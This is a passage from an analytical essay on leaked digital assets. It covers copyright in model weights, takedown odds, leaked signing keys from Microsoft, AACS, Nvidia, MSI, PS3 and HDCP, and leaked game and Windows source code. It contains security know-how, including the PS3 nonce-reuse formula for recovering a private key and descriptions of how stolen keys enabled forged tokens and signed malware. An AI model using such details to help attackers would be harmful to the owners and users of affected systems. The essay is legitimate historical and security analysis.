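Developers can reply that people choose the training data, design the model's structure, set up the training and decide which version to keep. Dykema argues similarly that although AI reportedly wrote about 90% of Claude Code, human choices in selecting, arranging and revising the material can still earn narrower copyright protection. Narrow protection might be enough for a leak, because the people sharing the file are copying all of it exactly.

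Another argument for copyright in model weights is that copyright covers compiled programs, even though a compiled program is a long string of numbers that no programmer typed, so perhaps it also covers the numbers that training produces. However, a compiler translates what the programmer wrote, so the programmer's expression survives in the result. Most of the text used to train a language model was written by other people, and the developer's own choices affect the weights only indirectly. On balance, the case against copyright seems stronger, at least for weights that come straight out of a largely automatic training run, but the question remains open.

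Whether anyone holds an exclusive right in model weights has mattered little for removals from GitHub. Meta swore that it was authorised to act for the owner of such a right in LLaMA, and GitHub disabled 403 projects without anyone ruling on whether the right existed. The uncertainty would matter more if a user contested a removal or a host refused to make one. It would also matter for models fine-tuned from leaked weights, since the owner would need to show that the new model still contains something protected.

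Trade secret protection does not depend on authorship. It can cover any information that is valuable because it is secret, provided the owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. A developer can use it against an employee or hacker who takes the weights, and against a buyer who knows they are stolen. *Vibe Coding* calls trade secrecy the main legal tool that AI authorship leaves intact, but only for code that never becomes public. The same limit would make it less useful once thousands of strangers have a torrent of the weights than after a private theft. An owner also cannot enforce a trade secret with a DMCA notice, because GitHub accepts those only for copyright complaints.

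### The chance of removing every copy

Even a very effective removal campaign will probably miss something. Suppose there are *n* copies of a file and the owner gets each one removed with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that no copy survives is

*pⁿ*.

If the owner has a 99% chance of removing each of 500 copies, the chance of removing all of them is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. On average, five copies would remain. To have an even chance of removing all 500, the owner would need about a 99.86% chance of removing each one.

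Real removals are correlated. If all 500 copies are in one GitHub fork network, a single notice can remove them together, so a 99% chance that GitHub accepts the notice is a 99% chance of removing every copy. Copies that are harder to remove affect the owner's odds far more. If 490 copies are in that network and 10 are on other sites, each with an independent 50% chance of removal, the chance of removing every copy falls to 0.99 × 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%. The owner would still remove 98% of the copies on average. If even one copy is on a private hard drive that the owner can't find, the chance of removing every copy is zero.

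People also keep making new copies. Let *m* be the average number of new copies made from each existing copy before it disappears. If *m* is 0.5, 500 copies lead to 250, then 125, and the leak eventually dies out. If *m* is 1.2, they lead to 600, then 720, and the owner has more copies to remove after each round of notices. A fast takedown lowers *m* by leaving less time for copying, but it can also raise *m* by annoying people into making more copies. This happened in 2007 with the AACS key, a leaked secret number for unlocking copy-protected film discs.

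An owner who can't remove every copy may still be able to keep most people from finding one, though not those who are determined to. In the earlier example of 500 copies, if 99% are gone but the old links are still scattered around the internet, someone who tries 10 links at random has about a 10% chance of finding one that works. Someone who tries 100 has a 63% chance, and someone who tries all 500 will almost certainly succeed.

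That estimate is too favorable to the owner when a forum or a popular project directs people to a working copy. Claw-code made the contents of the Claude Code leak easier to find than any of the direct copies had. But searching for a leaked file can be dangerous. Within 24 hours of the leak, criminals had put up fake "leaked Claude Code" projects on GitHub, some of which appeared near the top of Google's results. Trend Micro found that the downloads installed one program that steals passwords and cryptocurrency wallets and another that routes strangers' internet traffic through the victim's computer.

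Trend Micro found 104 GitHub projects with related names created in the week after the leak, and confirmed that two were spreading malware. Most projects a searcher would find were therefore probably not malicious, although the malicious ones were unusually easy to find. GitHub blocked one of the accounts behind them, but Trend Micro later found the campaign running from another account with almost the same name.

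## Leaked keys, which their owners could sometimes cancel

A secret key is about the hardest kind of file to remove from the internet, because it is short. The number that unlocked HD DVD and Blu-ray films in 2007 takes 32 characters to write out and was about 15 billion times smaller than the LLaMA weights. People could post it in a comment, and some printed it on T-shirts. But the owner of a leaked key can sometimes make every copy useless at once, without finding any of them.

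### How an owner cancels a key

Signing keys come in pairs. The owner signs with a private key, and devices check the signature with the matching public key. So if the private key leaks, the owner has to change which public keys the devices trust.

How an owner cancels a leaked key depends on the system. A company that signs Windows software has a certificate, a file in which an outside authority confirms that a public key belongs to that company. The authority can put the certificate on a revocation list, which computers download and check. A phone maker can replace the old public key with an update, and the film industry can press new discs that need a different key. An online service only has to delete the key from its own servers.

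A revocation list protects only the machines that receive it. *Repeatable Supply Chain Security Failures in Firmware Key Management* (Matrosov and Pagani, 2025) describes a delay in updating the list of software that PCs should refuse to load at startup. Microsoft added some unsafe programs to its version in July 2024. The UEFI Forum, an industry body, did not add them to the version that many non-Microsoft systems used, so those systems remained vulnerable to a publicly known attack for around six months.

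Cancelling a key can also do damage, because devices will then reject the genuine software that the owner signed with it unless the owner signs that software again and gets it to customers.

### Microsoft's login key

The owner of a leaked key is best placed to cancel it when the owner also runs the computers that check the key's signatures. Microsoft ran those computers in 2023, when a hacking group used one of its keys to read the email of senior US officials. The fullest account is the US Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024).

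When someone logs in to a Microsoft email account, Microsoft's identity system issues a signed token. The mail service checks the signature and lets the holder in. The group, which Microsoft calls Storm-0558 and investigators link to the Chinese government, had obtained a signing key, so it could make its own tokens and get into accounts without anyone's password.

Microsoft had created the key in 2016 for consumer accounts and planned to retire it in March 2021, but postponed doing so. That same year it stopped replacing its consumer keys, because replacing them by hand had contributed to a major outage. It had no alert for aging keys, so this one still worked in 2023.

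The key should have opened only consumer mailboxes. But Microsoft published its consumer and business keys through a common service, and had not properly updated the software that was supposed to tell them apart. So the mail service accepted tokens for business accounts that were signed with a consumer key. That gave Storm-0558 access to essentially any mailbox on Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service for organisations.

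The group used this access selectively. It got into accounts at 22 organisations, along with 503 related personal accounts, at least 391 of them in the United States. The victims included Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, the US ambassador to China and a member of Congress. The group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

The first known access was on 15 May 2023, but the intrusion may have started earlier, because Microsoft's standard logs went back only 30 days. The State Department noticed something odd on 15 June and contacted Microsoft the next day. Its analysts had written their own alert, called Big Yellow Taxi, using a log that few other victims had because Microsoft supplied it only to customers with a premium licence.

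Microsoft disabled the key on 24 June, eight days after the State Department's report and 40 days after the first known access. The Board also writes that Microsoft only worked out on 26 June that the group was forging tokens, so the order of these events is unclear. By 27 June Microsoft had cleared stored data from its systems so that tokens already made with the key would stop working.

The revocation took effect almost immediately. Storm-0558 tried to make new tokens, failed, and went back to phishing (tricking people into giving up their logins). Microsoft no longer signed anything with the key, so any new signature had to come from the intruders, which helped investigators pick out their activity in the logs. The group still had the emails it had copied before the key was revoked.

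Microsoft could not establish how or when Storm-0558 got the key. It investigated 46 hypotheses, including an insider who stole the key when Microsoft created it and a quantum computer able to break the encryption. In September 2023 Microsoft published what it called the most probable explanation, that a signing system had crashed in April 2021 and saved a snapshot of its memory with the key inside. According to this explanation, staff then moved the snapshot to a less protected network, where the group could reach it through an engineer's account.

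Microsoft soon realised that it had no such snapshot. It told the Board in November 2023 that the published account was inaccurate, but did not correct it until 12 March 2024, after the Board had asked about it repeatedly. Storm-0558 did break into Microsoft's network in 2021, using the device of an engineer who had joined when Microsoft bought Affirmed Networks, but no direct evidence connects that intrusion to the key. The Board could not rule out that the group had taken other keys. The stolen key dated from 2016, so the group might have held it for years before anyone saw it in use.

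### The AACS disc key

AACS is the copy protection on HD DVD and Blu-ray discs. On 11 February 2007 a forum user called arnezami posted a key that worked on every disc then on sale. A computer has to hold the key in memory while it plays a film, so arnezami was able to find it by watching the memory, without breaking into a company.

The organisation that licensed AACS had planned for this. A player unlocks a film by combining its own secret keys with a block of data on the disc. The organisation could change that block on new discs so that neither the published key nor players with cancelled keys could unlock them. On 16 April it announced that it had cancelled the keys of certain software players, whose users needed an update to play discs mastered after 23 April. The old key would still unlock the discs people already owned, because the data on them could not be changed.

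The licensing body also tried to suppress the number. From 17 April it sent legal notices to websites and Google. On 1 May it wrote to Digg, a news site where users voted stories onto the front page. Digg deleted posts and closed accounts. Its users responded by filling the site with the number until Digg's founder promised to stop deleting it. A Google search for the number returned nearly 300,000 results the next morning and almost 700,000 by the end of that week.

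The revocation did not work for long either. The first discs with the new key were due in shops around 24 May, more than three months after the leak. On 17 May someone claimed to have extracted the new key from a preview disc, and on 23 May an anonymous commenter posted it on a blog. The licensing body could change the key again, but every player had to contain the current key to work, and the public owned the players.

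### Nvidia's certificates

In early 2022 an extortion group called Lapsus$ published files stolen from the chip maker Nvidia. It claimed to have a terabyte of data and released about 20 gigabytes, according to HotHardware's *Oh Great, Hackers Are Using Stolen NVIDIA Certificates To Sign Windows Malware*. The release included two certificates and the means to sign software with them.

Both certificates had already expired, one in 2014 and the other in 2018, but Windows still accepted them for drivers, the programs that control hardware and have deep access to the computer. ITPro's *Leaked Nvidia certificates used to sign malware bypassing Windows detection* attributes this to a rule that exempted certificates issued before 29 July 2015 from needing a trusted timestamp. Tom's Hardware's *Leaked Nvidia Code-Signing Certificate Now Being Used by Malware* reports that security specialist Bill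 Demirkapi warned about the gap and that, within hours, another researcher found malware with Nvidia's signature.

Microsoft can block a driver or certificate through Windows security updates, but it acts after someone notices and reports the abuse. Blocking an old Nvidia certificate outright also risks disabling genuine drivers on computers that still need them.

Criminals were still using the stolen certificate months later. Sophos' *Signed driver malware moves up the software trust chain* describes a malicious driver that shuts down security programs, a step attackers take before encrypting a victim's files for ransom. The driver resembled tools used by attackers linked to the Cuba ransomware. Sophos dates the version signed with Nvidia's certificate to 20 September 2022 and says the certificate had already been revoked, but doesn't say when.

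The leak probably made little difference to these attackers. Sophos found 11 versions of the driver, and only one had Nvidia's signature. Seven had a signature from Microsoft's hardware programme, the earliest from August, and three used certificates from two Chinese companies. A criminal who could no longer use the Nvidia certificate had other ways to get a driver signed.

### Android makers' platform certificates

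A phone maker signs the core of its version of Android with a platform key. An app signed with the same key can get the same powers as the operating system. A thief with the key can write an app that reads everything on the phone, or disguise malware as an update to one of the maker's own apps.

On 30 November 2022 Google published a report on ten leaked platform certificates, with examples of malware signed with each. Rapid7's *Leaked Android Platform Certificates Create Risks for Users* (2022) dates the report's filing to 11 November, but 9to5Google writes that Google had known since May. The affected companies included Samsung, LG and the chip maker MediaTek.

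These makers could have replaced their keys long before Google's report. Security Boulevard's *Android app signing keys leaked and used to sign malware* (2022) explains that Android lets developers move an app to a new key through an ordinary update. The Play Store's rules on changing keys did not cover the system apps that makers install themselves. Some of the malware dated from 2016, yet Samsung was still signing apps with a leaked key within days of the report. Replacing that key would have taken a lot of work. *Leaked Signing Keys Are Being Used to Sign Malware* (Schneier, 2022) repeats a list of apps that depended on it, including Samsung's payment app and voice assistant.

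Google and the makers mostly tried to catch the malware instead. Google scanned apps and system images for it, and said it had no indication of any in the Play Store. Samsung said it had issued security patches since 2016 and that there had been "no known security incidents", according to a statement quoted in CyberGhost's *Samsung Leaked Its Android App-Signing Key*. The samples prove that someone signed malware with the keys, but not that it reached many phones.

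### Keys built into PCs

In spring 2023 a ransomware gang called Money Message stole about 1.5 terabytes of data from MSI, a maker of gaming computers and motherboards. It demanded $4 million, and published data when MSI did not pay. The release included keys for signing firmware, the software that starts a computer before the operating system loads. Help Net Security's *MSI’s firmware, Intel Boot Guard private keys leaked* lists firmware signing keys for 57 products and Intel Boot Guard keys for 116. Binarly's *Leaked MSI Source Code with Intel OEM Keys* (2023) puts the Boot Guard figure at 166, which may be a misprint.

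Boot Guard checks a computer's firmware before running it. The manufacturer burns a fingerprint of its public key into fuses in the computer's chips. At startup, the computer compares the key that comes with the firmware against this fingerprint, then uses the key to check the rest of the firmware. Nobody can rewrite the fuses, so malicious software can't replace the trusted key, but the manufacturer can't replace it after a leak either.

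Binarly found that the keys leaked from MSI also weakened protection on some devices from Intel, Lenovo and Supermicro, and warned that revoking such keys can take years or be impossible. Schneier (2023), in *Micro-Star International Signing Key Stolen*, quotes a warning that MSI lacked the automated patching that Dell and HP had, so it was poorly placed to deliver updates even where they would help.

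According to Duo's *Intel BootGuard Firmware Signing Keys Found in MSI Data Leak*, an attacker would still need deep access to a particular computer to install altered firmware. Binarly examined the firmware on MSI's website and concluded that nobody had planted malicious code in it. Binarly's Matrosov and Pagani were still discussing the leak in October 2025 and mentioned no attack that used the keys.

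They did report a new leak of the same kind. In March 2025 someone alerted Binarly to Boot Guard private keys from the laptop manufacturer Clevo in a firmware update package that also contained manuals and internal tools.

Another leak involved a key that manufacturers could replace. Secure Boot, a later check in the startup process, depends on a platform key stored in rewritable memory. AMI, which supplies firmware to computer makers, had created test keys labelled "DO NOT TRUST", and many makers shipped computers with them. Around January 2023, the private half of one of these keys appeared on GitHub. *Compromising the Secure Boot Process* (Schneier, 2024) reports that only a four-character password protected it. GitHub received a takedown notice that June.

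Binarly publicised the problem in July 2024 under the name PKfail. It had found test keys in about 10% of 80,000 firmware images spanning more than ten years. By October 2025, Matrosov and Pagani had seen almost no affected firmware that year. The PKfail and Boot Guard keys protect the startup of the same kinds of computer, but makers could fix only the PKfail key, because it is stored in rewritable memory. The improvement is mostly in newly released firmware, and an older PC remains exposed until someone updates it.

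### Game consoles and HDMI

The hackers who broke the PlayStation 3's security did not need to steal a key from Sony. At a conference in Berlin in December 2010, a group called fail0verflow explained how to calculate one from signatures that Sony had already published. Sony's system was supposed to choose a new random number *k* for each signature, but it used the same one repeatedly. A signature *s* has the form

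*s* = (*z* + *rd*)/*k*,

where *z* is calculated from the signed software, *r* follows from *k*, and *d* is the private key. The arithmetic uses remainders after division by a known prime. If two signatures share the same *k*, anyone can calculate

*k* = (*z*₁ − *z*₂)/(*s*₁ − *s*₂), and then *d* = (*s*₁*k* − *z*₁)/*r*.

The PlayStation 3 had resisted hackers for four years. According to GamesIndustry.biz's *Hackers destroy PS3 security in response to OtherOS removal*, a group of hackers broke its security because Sony had removed the option to run Linux on it. George Hotz, known for hacking the iPhone, soon published the console's root key, which people could use to run their own software or pirated games.

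TechSpot's *Hacker releases PlayStation 3 root key* reports that changing the key would require new hardware. GameSpot's *PS3 hackers make breakthroughs* repeats a fail0verflow member's remark to the BBC that "there is no recovery from this". Later firmware could add checks, but consoles whose owners didn't install it still accepted the published key. By 11 January 2011 Sony was suing Hotz and members of fail0verflow, as discussed in MetaFilter's *Sony Sues PS3 Hackers* (2011), which could punish or deter people but could not change the consoles.

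The PlayStation 5 had a similar problem fifteen years later. Notebookcheck reported that keys said to come from its processor appeared online on 31 December 2025 and spread across forums and wikis. The keys let people decrypt and study the console's startup code, which makes it easier to look for flaws but does not by itself allow pirated games to run. Tom's Hardware's *PlayStation 5 ROM keys leaked* explains that the keys are part of the chip, so Sony could change them only in consoles it had not yet built.

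The owner was worst off with HDCP, Intel's system for encrypting video sent from a player to a screen, for example through an HDMI cable. Each licensed device has a public ID and a set of secret numbers, which HDCP's administrators calculate by adding up 20 rows chosen from the 40 in a secret table. If a pirate copied one device's numbers, new films could carry a list that made players reject that device's ID.

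In September 2010 someone posted the whole table, known as the master key. Dark Reading's *Intel Confirms HDCP Encryption Key Leak* reports that Intel soon confirmed it was genuine. Anyone could now calculate the secret numbers for any of the about 138 billion valid IDs (the number of ways to choose 20 rows from 40). Blocking forged IDs one at a time was hopeless, and blocking every valid ID would have disabled every licensed television and player.

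TechSpot's *Intel leaked HDCP master key is real but it's no big deal* quotes Intel as expecting HDCP to remain effective, partly because Intel could take legal action against anyone selling devices that exploited the leak. The difficulty of using the key also helped protect HDCP. Schneier (2010), in *Master HDCP Key Cracked*, quotes an assessment that HDCP needed custom hardware, so the likely pirates were manufacturers rather than people with a laptop. Bunnie Studios describes one known use of the key, an open-source device that places new images over encrypted video without decrypting the original. Its designer argued that this use was legal.

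### How long a leaked key stays dangerous

A leaked key remains useful for as long as devices trust it. Suppose that a fraction *u* of those devices stops trusting it each month. After *t* months, the share still exposed is

(1 − *u*)^*t*.

If 10% of the devices install an update each month, 28% are still exposed after a year. If the key is built into the hardware, the exposed share falls only as people replace their machines. If 12% are replaced each year, 88% are still exposed after one year and 53% after five. These rates are illustrative, but they show why Microsoft could finish within days while some Boot Guard keys will probably stay useful for a decade.

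| Key | What the owner could change | What stayed exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 2023 | Its own servers | Emails already copied |
| AACS, 2007 | New discs and players | All discs already sold |
| Nvidia, 2022 | Windows, with Microsoft's help | PCs without the updates |
| Android makers, 2022 | Apps and phones, through updates | Phones without the updates |
| PC platform keys, 2023 | Firmware, through updates | PCs without the updates |
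| MSI's Boot Guard keys, 2023 | New hardware only | All affected PCs |
| PlayStation 3, 2011 | New hardware, later firmware | Consoles on old firmware |
| HDCP, 2010 | New versions of the system | All devices using the old version |

How much harm a leaked key does depends on more than how long it stays dangerous. Microsoft's key was the easiest to cancel, but canceling a key limits harm only after the owner learns of the theft. A capable group used the key in secret before Microsoft knew it had been stolen, and caused the most serious documented harm. Nobody could cancel the Boot Guard keys, yet no attack using them is publicly known.

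### Binding weights to hardware

A copied set of model weights can run without anyone's approval. The developer can withdraw the model from its own service, but the stolen copy will still work on any suitable computer. In the Microsoft case, the closest equivalent to stolen weights is the 60,000 emails, which stayed readable after the key stopped working.

Some proposals would make weights depend on a key. In confidential computing, a chip has a protected area that even the machine's administrator can't read. The developer stores the weights encrypted. Before the weights can run, the chip uses a built-in secret to prove that it is genuine and running approved software. The developer's server then sends the decryption key, and the chip decrypts the weights inside the protected area. Someone who copies the file from a disk gets only encrypted data, and the developer can refuse to send the key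 to a chip it no longer trusts.

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 20 industry leaders, officials and other experts to rank ways of improving AI security. Confidential computing came fourth for importance, and a "tamper-proof secure weight module", specialised hardware built to protect weights from theft or misuse, came eighth. Neither was among the top six for cost-effectiveness. The ranking reflects expert opinion, and some of the researchers work for companies that sell AI security products or services.

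Nvidia has offered confidential computing on data-centre chips since the H100, the generation after the chips that trained LLaMA. The weight module is still a proposal from Gekker and colleagues, who want engineers to design and build it.

The history of keys gives some reason to doubt that binding weights to particular chips would protect them. People extracted the AACS key from players they owned, and the PlayStation 5's keys apparently came out of its chips. AI developers have an advantage over film studios and console makers, since they can keep the hardware in guarded data centres instead of selling it to the public. But if someone gets the decrypted weights out of even one chip, that copy will run on other hardware, and cancelling the chip's access will not affect it. Binding also doesn't protect unencrypted copies elsewhere, such as in a backup or on the machines that trained the model.

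## What recipients could do with leaked source code and game engines

Leaked source code, unlike a leaked signing key, usually needs additions before it works, and the recipient may be unable to get them.

In September 2020, someone posted a torrent of the source code for Windows XP and Windows Server 2003, two operating systems from the early 2000s, on 4chan. Within about a week, a hobbyist had compiled both. But according to Tom's Hardware's *Windows XP Source Code Leaked, Posted to 4chan* (2020), the result lacked several components, including winlogon.exe, which handles logins. People who just wanted to use Windows XP were therefore better off with an old installation disc.

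### What a recipient has to add

Someone looking for security flaws can start reading leaked code right away. Running the program, changing it or selling it can take much more:

- Build tools. A large product may compile only with one old version of a compiler, plus libraries (ready-made code) that the owner licensed from other companies.
- Missing parts. When the code for iBoot, which starts up an iPhone, appeared online in 2018, nobody could compile it because files were missing, as MacRumors reported in *iPhone Source Code From iOS 9 Leaked on Github* (2018). A game also needs its artwork, sound and levels.
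- People who understand the code. The original programmers know why they arranged it as they did and what breaks if someone changes it. A recipient has to work that out from the text.
- Servers. An online game needs computers that match players and store their accounts. Code for running those services may leak, but the recipient still has to pay for the machines and attract the players.
- Legal freedom to sell the result. After a leak of Windows code in 2004, Microsoft (2004) warned that it was illegal to post, download or use it. An anonymous hobbyist can ignore such a warning more easily than a company with customers and a bank account.

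### Modders, cheat makers and historians

Valve, an American game developer, planned to release Half-Life 2 in September 2003. That month Axel Gembe, a German hacker and a fan of the series, got onto Valve's servers and downloaded the source code. The code became public on 2 October. In *Outlook not so good*, Willison (2003) reported that it was 100 megabytes and that Valve had confirmed it was genuine. The biggest worry at the time was that people would use the code to cheat.

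The game came out in November 2004, more than a year late. Kotaku's account of the delay shows that Valve had already missed its September 2003 release date when the code appeared. The leak may have added to the delay, though nobody outside Valve can say by how much. German police arrested Gembe in May 2004, and a court later gave him two years' probation. By then it was too late to recall the files, and fans eventually used them to rebuild levels that Valve had abandoned. The finished game still sold millions of copies.

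Grand Theft Auto V had been on sale for ten years when its code became public. Hackers reportedly took the code from its developer, Rockstar, in September 2022. According to Bailey's *GTA 5 is effectively open source now*, cheat makers and other hackers then traded it privately for more than a year, until public downloads began on 24 December 2023. The publisher, Take-Two, responded with takedown notices. TechSpot reports that one download link quickly disappeared from the chat service Discord, but that people then shared the file in other groups through the anonymity network Tor.

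Much of what is known about the GTA V leak comes from social media. SiliconANGLE tried to authenticate the first reports and could not (*GTA V source code allegedly leaked*, 2023). The reports are more credible now because modders, who alter games for fun, had a custom version running within days. Modders had an advantage over most recipients of leaked code, because anyone who had bought the game already had its artwork, sound and levels.

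Even so, porting the game to other platforms was slow. In March 2024, three months after the public leak, a group was trying to get it running on the Nintendo Switch, Linux and Android. GameSpot's *GTA 5 Modders Reportedly Trying To Make Switch And Android Ports* (2024) mentions a screenshot of the loading screen with an Android error message.

The public leak probably did little to help cheat makers. Bailey cites Tez2, a long-standing member of the Rockstar fan community, who said that some cheat developers had been using the code since 2022 and that Rockstar had designed its newer defences to account for this. Cheat makers mostly need to read the code, so they could benefit from it long before anyone had a version that ran. If Tez2 is right, the people who held the code privately had already used up much of its value before the public leak.

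Historians of games need even less to make use of a leak. In July 2020 a collection of Nintendo files leaked that enthusiasts called the "gigaleak". Vice's *A Massive Leak of Nintendo Source Code Is Causing Chaos* lists source code for F-Zero and a Zelda game, prototypes of Super Mario Kart and a full development history of two Pokémon games. These files were interesting as they stood because they recorded how a very secretive company had worked. Their age made them more valuable to historians, whereas a cheat maker or a competitor would have preferred newer files.

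### Attempts to sell stolen game engines

If leaked code were very useful to rival studios, thieves should be able to sell it. The known attempts are discouraging for thieves.

In June 2021 hackers offered to sell files from Electronic Arts (EA) for $28 million. They had bought login cookies for EA's internal chat service, posed as an employee and persuaded IT support to let them into the company network. Fortune (2021) reports that they took the code for the football game FIFA 21 and for Frostbite, the engine behind Battlefield and several other EA series. In total, they took more than 780 gigabytes.

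The hackers found no buyer. The Record's *Hackers leak full EA data after failed extortion attempt* explains that most criminal groups want personal or financial data, and this was mostly source code. The hackers then tried to extort EA, publishing 1.3 gigabytes on 14 July and the rest on 26 July. The data then spread by torrent. EA said it did not expect any effect on its games or business. It had reason to play down the leak, but no later damage is publicly known. EA released the next FIFA game that autumn, so the stolen one was soon out of date.

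The one claimed success is the sale of code from CD Projekt, the Polish studio behind The Witcher 3 and Cyberpunk 2077. Hackers broke into the company's systems in February 2021, and the company announced that it would not negotiate. According to *Hacked Witcher 3, Cyberpunk 2077 Source Code Allegedly Sold* (Tom's Hardware, 2021), the group apparently published the code of Gwent, a card game, and put the rest up for auction. MCV reports that the starting price was $1 million, or $7 million for an immediate sale.

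On 11 February the security firm KELA reported that the auction had closed. The sellers said they had accepted an offer from outside the forum, on condition that they would not distribute or sell the files again. Game Informer (2021) reproduces KELA's message, which mentions the studio's REDengine as well as its games. Nobody has identified the buyer or the price, and the evidence for the sale is essentially the sellers' claim. Sellers who received no bids would have had good reason to invent a buyer. In June 2021 CD Projekt said that data from the attack was circulating online, so a real buyer would not have kept exclusive access for long.

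Gameranx repeated an allegation that the code of Grand Theft Auto V also failed to attract a buyer at one point.

The asking prices were high compared with the legal alternative. In 2021 any studio could use Unreal Engine, including its source code, and pay a standard royalty of 5% on a game's revenue beyond the first $1 million. If a game earns *R*, the royalty is

0.05 × (*R* − $1 million).

A game would have to earn $561 million before Unreal's royalty reached the $28 million that EA's hackers wanted, and $141 million before it reached the $7 million price on CD Projekt's files. Unreal also came with documentation, regular updates and permission to sell the finished game. Stolen code was therefore a poor way to get an engine, though a studio might still have paid for a look at a rival's methods.

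### Whether competitors used leaked code

There is no well-documented case of a competitor selling a product built on the leaked code of any game or operating system in this section. The closest example from another leak is claw-code, one developer's free rewrite of Anthropic's Claude Code.

This absence is good evidence against the claim that rivals take leaked code and sell a copy of it. If a game or operating system reused large amounts of someone else's code, thousands of customers would have it and the code's owner could examine it. Employees might also talk. The absence is much weaker evidence against the possibility that a programmer reads a leaked file at home, learns how a competitor solved a problem and writes something similar at work.

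Emulator developers have had to think more carefully than most about what to do with leaked code. An emulator lets a computer run games made for a console, and writing one involves working out how the console behaves. In May 2020, two months before the gigaleak, other Nintendo files had appeared that seemed ideal for this work. They included startup and operating system code for the Wii and enough of the hardware design to build an iQue Player, the Chinese version of the Nintendo 64, from scratch. Hackaday's *No, the Nintendo Leak Won't Help Emulator Developers, and Here's Why* (2020) traces the files to BroadOn, a small company that Nintendo had hired.

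Developers of Dolphin, a GameCube and Wii emulator, had good reason to be interested in the files, but Lioncache, one of its contributors, told Vice that they had not looked at them and did not want to, because using the code could "taint the project" and invite a lawsuit. According to Hackaday, Nintendo 64 emulator developers had been avoiding a different leak, the Oman Archive, since 1999.

This caution goes back at least to the early 1980s, when companies wanted to sell computers that could run programs for IBM's PC, whose startup software was under copyright. IBM accused one of them, Eagle, of copying it. Eagle settled and agreed to write its own version, but never recovered from the lost sales. Compaq and Phoenix made compatible software legally by using clean rooms, in which the people writing the new code have not seen the original. An emulator developer who has read a leak can no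 longer join that team.

Lawyers and developers don't entirely agree on how strictly a project must avoid leaked material. Hackaday treats any use of the leaked documents as a breach of copyright. Tom Dietrich, a copyright lawyer quoted in Vice's *Using Leaked Nintendo Source Code Poses Serious Legal Risk to Emulators*, said Nintendo would need direct evidence of its code in the emulator, and that looking at the leak for guidance would not be enough. Dietrich is probably closer to copyright law, which doesn't protect ideas. Someone who studied the files could still be liable under trade secret law, if Nintendo could prove it.

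The risk looks different to an open project and to a closed company. Suppose that using a leak saves work worth *S*, and that the user would lose *L* if caught, which happens with probability *p*. Ignoring ethics, the leak is worth using only if

*pL* < *S*.

Dolphin's developers estimated in 2019 that they had put about $10 million of work into it. If the leak would have saved them another $1 million and a lawsuit would have destroyed the project, using the leak would have been worthwhile only if the chance of being caught was below 10%. Nintendo can scan all of Dolphin's published code, so it would not have been worth the risk. A company that keeps its code secret, and whose staff only study the leak, might be much less likely to be caught. So the people who publicly refuse to look at a leak may be the ones its owner could catch most easily.

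Leaked code also becomes outdated while a competitor is learning to use it, especially if the owner releases a new version every year. These leaks do not seem to have created rival products. They may have taught some programmers a few things, but that effect cannot be measured from the record. AI rewriting tools like the one behind claw-code may make future leaks easier for rivals to use.

### Security flaws in leaked operating systems

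Attackers can benefit from an operating system's code just by finding a mistake in it that also exists on other people's computers, without building or selling an operating system themselves.

On 12 February 2004, Microsoft learned that parts of the source code for Windows 2000 and Windows NT 4.0 were circulating online. *Source Code Leak Raises Issues* (Cherry, 2004) describes them as a small portion of the complete code. *First Exploit Surfaces from Leaked Windows Code* (BetaNews, 2004) traced them to Mainsoft, a partner company that used Windows code in one of its products. They did not come from a breach of Microsoft's own network.

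Within three days, someone had found a flaw in version 5 of the Internet Explorer browser. A specially made image could let an attacker run programs on the user's computer, according to a SecurityTracker (2004) alert dated 15 February. The finder credited the leaked code and named the exact file. The official record, NVD's *CVE-2004-0566*, classifies the flaw as an integer overflow, in which a number grows too large for the space the program gives it and turns into a wrong value.

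The flaw did not affect version 6 of the browser. Microsoft said it had already found the problem itself and fixed it in the latest release, so only people who had not upgraded were at risk.

Microsoft also sent letters to people who had downloaded the code and set up warnings for people searching for it on file-sharing networks. eWeek's *Leaked Code Still Could Bear Malicious Fruit* reports that many legitimate security researchers avoided the files, partly for fear of legal trouble, while malicious hackers began searching them immediately. Experts at the time expected few real weaknesses to turn up, because the code was old and incomplete.

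That expectation was partly wrong. If a company rewrote a random tenth of its code every year, about 12% of a leaked version would still be in use after 20 years. Real companies rewrite code much less evenly, and tend to leave low-level parts that seem to work alone.

In May 2026 the security researcher Matt Suiche gave the leaked Windows 2000 code to an AI agent called Twinkle. *From Y2K to Patch Tuesday 2025* (Twinkle, 2026) reports 45 possible flaws, of which 11 held up with high confidence. Four of the 11 matched flaws that Microsoft had fixed in 2006, 2013, 2023 and 2025. Attackers had exploited the one fixed in 2025, in the part of Windows that manages files on a disk, before the fix came out. Twinkle withheld details of the other seven because nobody had checked whether they still exist in current versions of Windows.

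Other people had found all four flaws first, and nothing connects the attackers to the leaked files, so those attacks don't show that the leak caused them. For one of the flaws, the leak was a worse starting point than the compiled program. Twinkle couldn't confirm how serious that flaw was because the leak was missing a file of definitions, but researchers had found the flaw years earlier by examining the compiled program.

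The link is more direct in another case. A researcher known as R00tkitSMM read the Windows Research Kernel, a separate leak of Windows code from around 2003, and found two new flaws that Microsoft fixed in 2016. GCVE's *CVE-2016-0040* (2016) records that attackers have exploited one of them. The attackers might have learned about it from the leaked code, Microsoft's fix or R00tkitSMM's published explanation.

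No attack is widely known to have come from the Windows XP leak. Vumetric's *Microsoft Windows XP Source Code Reportedly Leaked Online* (2020) notes that XP still ran on over 1% of laptops and desktops, so some direct targets remained. Sophos thought the source code would make serious flaws easier to find but suspected the leak was mostly harmless.

The people who first held Apple's iBoot code waited for it to age. Motherboard's *How a Low-Level Apple Employee Leaked Some of the iPhone's Most Sensitive Code* (2018) reports that an employee took the code in 2016 and shared it with five friends who researched ways to remove the iPhone's restrictions. They meant to keep it among themselves, but about a year later one of them passed it on, and by autumn 2017 strangers were showing off screenshots in a chat group. Someone then posted the code on Reddit, where a moderation program removed it and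 hardly anyone noticed. It became widely known only when it appeared on GitHub in February 2018.

By then the code was two years old. Apple said the security of its products did not depend on keeping their source code secret.

In September 2019 a researcher called axi0mX published checkm8, an attack on the permanent startup code of many iPhones. The attack required physical access to the phone. Although the leak involved closely related code, axi0mX attributed the discovery to studying Apple's fix for a similar flaw in a 2018 test version of its software (The Register, 2019). The leak later helped other researchers, who used the code in a detailed analysis of checkm8 published on Habr, a technology site.

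### Why model weights need fewer additions

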